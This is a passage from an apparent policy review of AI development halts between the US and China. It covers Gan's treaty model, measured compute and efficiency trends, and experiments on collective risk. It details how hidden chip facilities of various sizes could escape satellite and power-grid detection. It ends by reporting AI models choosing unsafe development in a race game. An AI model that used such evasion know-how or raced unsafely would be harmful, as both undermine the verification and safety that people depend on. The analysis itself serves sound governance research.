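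By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a detailed proposal for a US-China agreement, includes a five-year pause. Gan presents the model as a test that any such plan would have to pass.

The weakest step is the assumption that a follower wins strategic control by passing the frozen frontier. Gan points out that in the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited the full 36 months would get ahead, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same point. Its breakout therefore matters only if it can use its temporary lead before losing it. For instance, it could use cyberattacks to stop the leader from restarting.

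If only the final milestone counts, the follower has little reason to cheat, so the leader's temptation to cheat, rather than the follower's, limits how long the halt can last. Under the same equations, the halt then lasts until about month 22.8.

### What moves the date

Gan repeats the calculation with other inputs:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
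| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting training takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting training takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
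| The leader would win 45% of control in an open race | 25.7 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the halt lasts almost to its planned end in month 36. After month 31.8, a secret programme would not have time to catch up before both sides restart, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the halt cannot begin. A rise of about 74% is enough to prevent the halt.

*Speed of response.* Each month the victim needs to restart training shortens the halt by about four months. This supports Aarne and Petrie's worry about chips that block forbidden training, since the victim would first have to unlock its own chips. The effect would be smaller if such chips also slowed the cheater down.

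*Growth in computing power.* Faster growth shortens the halt considerably, while the length of full-speed development hardly affects how long the halt lasts. The baseline rate of doubling every six months is an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, gives the same rate for the computing power used to train machine-learning models since the early 2010s, which may not grow as fast as the total stock of chips a laboratory or country owns.

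In the baseline, the follower does less effective safety research than the leader. An agreement could commit both to the same standard, which would make the halt safer and so more valuable to both. In the simulations, this lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month halt from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan cuts the game's 10% chance by the same proportion, to 6.8%, and the halt then lasts until month 25.5.

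This step favors the proposal. The simulated risk falls by 0.7 percentage points and the game's risk by 3.2. Each percentage point adds about two months to the halt, so a 0.7-point cut would extend it by only a month or two. The gain is larger if development takes longer. With a 36-month takeoff, the risk remaining after a joint halt is 10.3%, most of it from the follower, and matched safety research reduces this to 1.5%.

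*Unequal prospects.* In Gan's model, the halt is shorter when the leader expects to do better in an open race, because the follower is then more tempted to cheat. In the repeated game, the leader was more likely to break a halt, since it had less to fear from a race. The results differ because Gan assumes that each state has the same share of control under the halt as it would have in a race, so a weak follower gets little from either and has more to gain from a successful breakout. In both models, the treaty would probably last longer if it gave the more tempted state somewhat better terms.

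### Rivals that are nearly equal

The six-month follower in the baseline gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, which slows as the follower approaches the leader. A follower with more computing power of its own slows less. If copying supplies 61% of its initial progress, the halt can last until month 8.0, and if it supplies 41%, until month 2.5. If the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in 6.0 months, and no halt can start.

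A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a halt between these two possible, but only for about five months.

If the states also have equal capability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, but that lead has to reach a certain size to be decisive. Gan measures the required lead by how long the same progress would take at full speed from the start.

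| Lead that makes a breakout decisive | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| Any lead at all | Never |
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months (the whole development period) | 22.8 |

In the model, therefore, a halt between the United States and China would be easier to keep while the United States is clearly ahead, but a leader with a comfortable advantage may see less reason to sign. The leader can also lengthen a halt by protecting its secrets. Halving the rate of diffusion at the start extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Slowing diffusion would require better security in the leader's laboratories, which the leader could arrange without anyone's consent. Export controls on chips are one way to slow the follower's research, although they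 might make the follower less willing to negotiate.

### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are much less extreme than those in the simulations it accompanies, where a 36-month halt carries a 2.3% chance of catastrophe and a race from the first day carries 80%. Gan also solves the game with the simulations' risks, and the result is awkward.

A state that restarts after finding a cheater wins back half of the strategic control, but only if it survives. That half is worth 2, so with an 80% chance of catastrophe it is worth 0.4 on average. The extra cost of development is 0.6, so the state would do better to stay paused, even before counting the added danger to its survival. A cheater can work this out too, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

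The threat becomes credible later, because safety research continues during the halt. In the model, a year of this research at the ordinary pace reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. After 6.1 months, a race is safe enough that the victim prefers it to waiting. The halt can then hold, but only until month 10.4. Nothing in the model keeps the two states in the halt for the first six months.

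A less dangerous technology doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two states carries a 28% chance, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the halt is then worth much less, so it lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The opening date also depends on how well safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured how much danger such research averts. If the research works more slowly than the model assumes, the threat becomes credible later, perhaps after the window has closed.

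A halt may also last without a credible threat. With the risk under a halt at 2.3%, C is about 2.7, so a secret breakout is worth more than the halt only to a government that puts the danger of advancing alone below about 29%. A government that thinks the danger is higher has no wish to cheat, as in the trust dilemma, so its rival doesn't need a credible threat. Without such a threat, a halt is at risk mainly when a government thinks that racing against a rival would be a disaster but that racing alone would be fairly safe. That combination is plausible, since many people blame the danger on competition and would trust themselves to be careful if they had no competitor.

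### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

The idea that a peaceful bargain can fail because power is shifting long predates the debate over AI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. He shows that they may fight even when they know everything about each other, not only when they misjudge each other.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing, so from next year A's chance will be only 40%. A can expect 56 a year from fighting now. If A waits, B can demand 48 a year, the income it would expect from a war next year, which leaves A with 52. A will therefore attack now if it cares mostly about later years.

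Both would be better off if B could promise A 60 a year forever. A would get more than the 56 it can expect from a war now, and B would get 40 instead of 24. But once B is stronger, it can get 48 by threatening war, so A doesn't believe the promise. In general, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus, which is what the states save by not fighting. Here B's expected payoff from war would rise by 24, which is more than the surplus of 20.

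Gan contrasts the model of a halt with Powell's, in which the balance of power shifts. During a halt, the visible gap in capability stays the same, but the speed at which either side could break out changes. An observer who compared only the two countries' best AI models would see no change until the halt collapsed.

The surplus from a halt also shrinks. At the start, each state gets 0.64 more from a halt than from a race, after paying for monitoring. By month 18 it gets only 0.04 more, so a small fear that the other side's position is improving could be enough to end the halt. Governments could see this coming, but the model solves each review date separately, so it doesn't show whether a state that expects the halt to fail in month 19 would leave in month 15, while it still has time to respond. Powell's reasoning suggests that it might.

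Powell describes another route to war that resembles the end of Gan's halt even more closely. A state may be able to deter an attack indefinitely but find that deterrence costs more than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried in a letter to John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, that the permanent cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could "drive us to war". Gan's states likewise stop paying for a halt they could still enforce.

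Concessions can also shift power, because states sometimes bargain over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell finds that concessions need not cause a war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but one that changes it a lot at once can. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, as in the example, a concession has to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to cause one. Opening a leader's data centres to inspectors might be a concession of this sort if it also gave away the leader's methods.

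In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the same reasoning to promises by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. Governments also change, so even a sincere promise might not bind the next one. These problems seriously weaken any halt that relies on money or reputation to restrain the leader.

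They think promises are more useful when the rival is unsure whether AI would bring a decisive advantage, or whether the United States would abuse that advantage. The promise then only has to lower the rival's fear somewhat, and it may only have to last until the rival expects to catch up.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only two countries. Scher and colleagues guess that a third country would catch up with a pact of two in perhaps a couple of years. That is close to Gan's 18.9 months, so even a halt that both members kept might end at about that time. The third country would also change the payoffs long before it caught up, because each member would have to consider whether its restraint was helping the other member or the third country.

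The model also covers only a single round. A breakout discovered late goes unpunished because it has already succeeded, and one discovered early leads the two states to race to the end. Repeated rounds might make cooperation easier, as Gan notes, because states would have more future benefits to lose. But they could also make it harder, because the threat of a permanent race fails Farrell and Maskin's renegotiation test. A lasting agreement would need something like their catch-up punishment.

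*Inspections and security.* In the model, the only cost of monitoring is the resources it uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security. Any such security cost would add to the resource cost, which can rise by only 74% before the baseline halt becomes impossible. If inspections leaked methods, that would also increase diffusion and shorten the window.

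*Finding a hidden programme.* The model also treats detection as a single rate that rises with spending, and assumes that every finding is true and public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheater will cheat through whichever part of the monitoring system is least likely to expose it. Monitoring is then only about as good as its weakest part, and extra spending on the other parts achieves little.

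Small programmes may be especially hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if a state actively conceals them. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research is equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the leader had the equivalent of a million H100s, this would be about 17,000, within the range that could stay hidden. Deterrence in the baseline needs only a modest chance of detection, so it might still work despite this difficulty, but the calculation does not support the idea that a breakout would have to be large.

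*Limits on computing power.* Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could restrict it. Take two equal states for which a breakout is decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months. If their computing power doubles every six months, the halt can hold until month 12.4. If the treaty slowed the doubling to once a year, the halt could hold until about month 28 under the same equations. If the stock of chips did not grow, the window would stay at about 17 months, and the halt could hold indefinitely as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

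A cap on chips would also make the end of a halt less dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a large amount of computing power unused for AI development, which it calls "dry tinder" because it could make progress extremely fast once the agreement dissolved. A cap would keep that stock smaller. It would also be more demanding for governments than the halt in the model, because the same chips run existing models for paying customers, and companies would have to give up growth in that business as well as the chance to train better models.

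## Measured AI progress and the numbers the models assume

Gan invented the governments' payoffs, but researchers have measured quantities close to several of the model's other inputs. How long a halt could last depends most on how fast computing power grows, how much computation a given capability needs, how far followers trail the leader, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Growth in computing power

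Gan assumes that each state's computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. The closest recent measurement is of spending. According to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, roughly a fourfold rise each year. OpenAI's spending rises about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months.

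These figures could understate or overstate growth in computing power. Chips get cheaper per operation, so computing power can grow faster than spending. But when a company buys chips that its rivals would otherwise have bought, its country's stock grows more slowly than its own. Companies also spend this much partly because they expect each new model to sell better than the last. A halt would remove that reason, so growth during a halt might be well below fourfold, in which case Gan's halt would last longer.

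The division of chips between countries points the other way. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. If that is all China has, it holds about 6% as many chips as everybody else combined. Gan's baseline assumes that the follower does its own research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Under Gan's rule that four times the computing power doubles research speed, a follower with 6% would do research nearly twice as fast as the baseline assumes, and the halt would probably end around month 10 instead of month 18.9. This is a rough estimate, since a count of chips doesn't account for their quality or how many each side uses for research.

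### How fast a fixed limit loosens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest estimate of efficiency gains. It found that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty cited an estimate of threefold.

One study put AI models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. It assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to newer models.

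They then wrote a model's capability as k × ln F + b, where F is its training computation, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To separate k from b, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family uses one training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability within a family should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

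The estimates are very uncertain, with a full range from 1x (no gain) to 50x a year. The first two LLaMA families give annual gains of 5x and 4x, while the third gives 20x. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third family's figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, equivalent to annual gains of about 2.8x, 3x and 4x.

Suppose a capability needs a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. If the compute required falls sixfold each year, it will be 10<sup>26</sup>/6<sup>t</sup> operations after t years. It reaches 10<sup>24</sup> when 6<sup>t</sup> = 100, which takes ln 100/ln 6, or about 2.6 years.

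| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until a 10<sup>26</sup> run needs only 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 3.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 20 times | 1.5 |

After 2.6 years, a treaty that capped training runs at 10<sup>24</sup>, as Scher and colleagues propose, would permit a capability that initially required 100 times more compute than the cap allowed. To keep the cap equally strict, the parties would have to either lower it sixfold every year, to 10<sup>22</sup> by then, or slow the research that reduces the compute needed.

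Efficiency gains might be smaller for small runs, which would help a treaty. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. If many discoveries work like this, a cap on run size would keep developers at scales where the newest methods help least. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility but lacked the data to test it, so they assume the same rate at every scale.

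### How far followers are behind

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar lag in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download) scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this lag roughly approximates the gap between the United States and China. The comparison covers only one skill and only released models, and laboratories in either country may have better unreleased ones.

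The lag between leading companies is probably shorter. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. The tenth model was therefore about four months behind the first.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way a thermometer does, so a gain of ten points may mean much more at one level than at another. Measuring a follower's lag in months partly avoids this problem, because it only requires knowing when the leader first did as well as the follower does now. However, the capability gap that a given lag represents depends on the leader's speed. If the leader has recently doubled its pace, a follower that is still six months behind has about twice as much ground to make up as before, and a halt signed at that moment would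 freeze the larger gap.

Benchmark lags don't measure strategic advantage, which the race models depend on. A six-month lead in cyberattack might let one state disable the other's data centres, while a similar lead in mathematics might have no military use. The number of copies a state can run also matters, and China could match the best American model but be able to run far fewer copies. No measurement therefore supports Gan's assumption that a follower wins strategic control by passing the frozen frontier, even though the six-month figure looks about right.

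### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from the AI evaluation group METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, at least on tasks with clear answers. The estimate has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and is based on a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic maintains.

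*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

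There are good reasons to doubt the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. After accounting for this extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, offered a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI was too weak to do much research. Anthropic's did the same a year later. Both laboratories may simply have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this reading fairly well. Three of its four measures show progress speeding up with the arrival of models trained to reason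 at length, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

Results are less impressive when AI works by itself. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had given six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate its work. The same month, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. AI seems to speed up research at least somewhat, but a twofold speedup for the whole field is not well established.

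None of these studies measured how fast research would go once large experiments stopped, which treaty designers need to know. A formula that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on LessWrong, allows a rough guess. In it, progress in algorithms is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>, where the labour can be human or AI. If a halt cut the computing power for experiments to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would run at 0.1<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 35%, of its former speed. The sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold, and it would take about seven years, instead of 2.6, before a 10<sup>24</sup> run could match an earlier 10<sup>26</sup> run.

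But if research labour grew tenfold at the same time, progress would run about 1.26 times as fast as before. Existing AI models might supply much of that labour, and a ban on training would not stop companies from running them. A halt that leaves research legal could therefore lose most of its effect on efficiency if AI became a good enough researcher.

The formula describes companies that are expanding both inputs, and no one has observed a leading laboratory lose nine tenths of its experiments. Progress could fall much further if researchers can judge their best ideas only in large runs, as Davidson's example suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on AI's share of research and on the use of computing power, but warns that these numbers would probably change if laboratories coordinated their pace.

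### Where enforcement breaks down

As the necessary computation falls, a forbidden run fits into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level of computation at which a control stops working its enforcement breaking point. They look for it in three tasks:

- Inspectors must stop the chips they already monitor from doing forbidden work. A lower threshold makes this more expensive, but inspectors can still check each chip or, as a last resort, cut the power.
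- They must track new chips. This should also remain possible for some years, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them.
- They must find existing chips that a state has hidden. This is where enforcement breaks down first.

A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks oddly large on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, an automatic classifier of satellite images detected every facility above 10 megawatts and none below. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small facilities, because there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1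 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them. That figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

To connect facility size with the falling threshold, suppose that an H100 manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. These are the rough times that different runs would take:

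| Size of the run | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

A facility barely large enough for satellites to detect would need about ten months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which leaves inspectors some time to find it by other means. After 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a facility a tenth of that size could reach the same capability in a month, and satellites would probably miss it.

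Current models may already be near this point. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation.

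In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the disclosure covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest, and guesses that one of the strongest took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By this estimate, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. A cheater would also have to know Anthropic's methods or run the experiments needed to rediscover them. These are fair points, but at the sixfold rate a threefold difference in computation is only about seven months of progress.

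Gan's model holds the cost of monitoring constant. If the programme that inspectors had to find kept shrinking, and the cost of the same chance of detection doubled every two years as a result, the baseline halt would end around month 10, even with Gan's figure for the follower's computing power.

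## Laboratory experiments on collective risk, thresholds and monitoring

Treaty models assume that governments work out which choice is best for them and expect others to do the same. Experimenters have tested this kind of reasoning by paying volunteers to play small games with a similar structure. The results support much of the theory, but groups often fail to cooperate even when every member would gain from it.

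### Groups that miss a target they all want

The best-known game comes from a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and co-authors. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats it. Six people each start with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

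A player who gives €2 in every round keeps €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk of losing everything is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At 10%, players do better on average if nobody gives. Most groups missed the target at that risk, but even at 90% only about half reached it.

When missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing everything, cheating at the last moment makes no sense. A player who withholds the final €2 from a fund that would otherwise reach €120 exchanges a certain €20 for a 10% chance of €22. The harder problem is deciding who pays. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show that any split that adds up to the target and asks no player for more than €36 is an equilibrium of this game. One player could give nothing while the other five gave €24 each,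 because each of the five would still rather keep €16 than probably lose everything. Every player therefore has a reason to hold back early and let the others make up the difference. If too many do so, the group runs out of rounds before reaching the target.

Two governments that both want a halt could fail in the same way, with each holding out for the version that requires less of it. Having representatives negotiate may not help. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which 630 students played a collective-risk game with a 90% chance of loss if the group missed its target, some of them through representatives they chose. The players tended to choose representatives who held back contributions and left others to cover the shortfall.

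Talking helps even when players can say very little. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 or 11 played a similar game, and a minimal way to share their mood and expectations was enough to reverse their inaction.

### A danger point that everyone knows

Barrett's coalition models give little hope for deep treaties, but a later argument gives more. If countries know exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, any country that relaxes its efforts brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on the others. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game of the same kind as the trust dilemma.

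*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

The group can reach 150 chips if each player buys all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each player then spends €6 and receives €7.50, for a gain of €1.50. If nobody buys any chips, each player loses €15.

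In other versions, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen. Suppose the group plans to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold falls. A player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have paid back. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 140 to 160, the expected loss is only €0.75, so it is not. The chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. With a wider range, the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy anything, even though with the 140 to 160 range each player would be €16 better off if the group bought 160 chips.

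Before choosing, the students proposed a target for the group and made pledges that did not bind them.

| Where the threshold could be | Theory | What the ten groups did | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Success possible | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Success possible | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | None avoided it | 55% |
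| 135 to 165 | Failure | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | One cut the risk by 7%, and the others did not reduce it | 18% |

This is unusually strong support for a prediction from game theory. The theory was wrong on one point, since it predicted that players outside the dividing line would buy no chips, but they bought some, mostly the cheap ones.

Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that a known threshold made success almost certain even when players did not know how much they would lose by crossing it. This fits the theory, since a player who might lose anything from €10 to €20 faces the same average loss as one who would lose exactly €15.

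### A capability limit when nobody knows where danger begins

The same calculation applies to a halt that would begin when AI reaches some level of capability. Suppose a state gains 1 from each further doubling of its training computation and would lose 6 in a catastrophe. The danger is equally likely to begin at any doubling within some range. If the other states have stopped at the bottom of the range, this state's expected loss from one more doubling is 6 divided by the number of doublings in the range. It should stop only if the range is narrower than six doublings, a 64-fold difference in computation. If experts can only place the danger within a thousandfold range, or about ten doublings, the expected loss is 0.6 and the state continues training.

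A government that put the loss from catastrophe at 20 would still stop. Enough fear can therefore make up for a lack of knowledge, but both governments would need to be that afraid.

Science that narrows the uncertainty about a threshold might not help until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The range shrinks from 100 chips in the last row of the table to 20 in the third, and still no group avoided catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg also doubt that early warnings would solve the problem, because such warnings can fail or give false alarms and tend to arrive late. Tests meant to show when an AI system is becoming dangerous could have all of these defects.

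Agreeing on a number would not be enough either. Pachocki's perplexity limit, for example, would be known exactly, but the danger would be as uncertain as before. A developer that privately thinks the limit is too cautious would therefore still gain by going a little past it. The students' pledges were also agreed numbers, and with the widest range only 18% of players kept them.

AI may be a harder case than the laboratory games, in which players at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. In *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), groups that did not know the odds did particularly badly. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups facing an uncertain threshold still contributed more than groups facing no threshold, but not enough to be safe.

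### How far the future keeps players honest

In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, and the probability of continuing serves as the discount factor. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared such games with games of a fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds made players cheat significantly less, by about as much as theory predicts.

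The theory predicts when cooperation will fail better than when it will succeed. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that when the payoffs cannot support cooperation, it falls to low levels as players gain experience. Players may not cooperate even when the payoffs can support it. Their 2016 paper, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and concluded that most players cooperate only when cooperation remains a good choice despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do.

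This doubt makes S matter. With the example payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), a halt needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, whatever S is. But if a state thinks its rival is as likely to race from the start as to keep the halt until somebody breaks it, the state needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. If S is −20 instead of 0, it needs at least 0.92.

Slow detection makes this worse, because the honest state gets S for longer. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, these are the chances of an honest rival that a state needs before pausing is its better choice:

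| Payoff from pausing while the rival races (S) | Response after one year | Response after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 6% |
| −20 | 37% | 56% |

The standard condition ignores S and is easily satisfied in all four cases. The experiments suggest it is too optimistic when the honest party has a lot to lose, as it would with AI. Faster inspections would then also help by limiting how much a state loses by trusting a rival that cheats, a benefit the standard condition leaves out.

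Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* reviews evidence that people cooperate more when they learn more, and sooner, about who is defecting. They also cooperate more when they can punish a defector while continuing to cooperate themselves. This favours sanctions over a return to racing as the first response to a breach, provided the sanctions are large enough to matter to a great power.

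### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses data from 338 people who played a race online in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the points if they were level. A winner could then lose everything they had earned, with a probability that rose with the share of their choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

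Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 61 points with the lowest risk, 27 with the middle one and 7 with the highest. Mutual restraint was therefore much better in the two riskier versions, but the players did not seem to count on it. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development. A simple evolutionary model of the game, at its main setting, had predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98% to 2%, although a version with more random behaviour fits the results better.

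The prize may explain some of this. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins all 100 points, and even in the riskiest version it carries only a 10% chance of losing everything. A player who makes that choice earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round. A halt to training has the same weakness if a small secret lead is decisive.

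Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, which raised the odds by roughly 80% for a player who was level and had just played safe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. These findings come from exploratory analyses made after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. The danger also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too, and the players could not sign an agreement. Still, if governments react to each other in this way, one ambiguous breach could lead both sides into a race that neither wanted.

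### AI players in the same games

Researchers have also given these games to AI models, partly because people increasingly let such systems act for them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran seven models through the same race. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model's behaviour varied much less than people's did.

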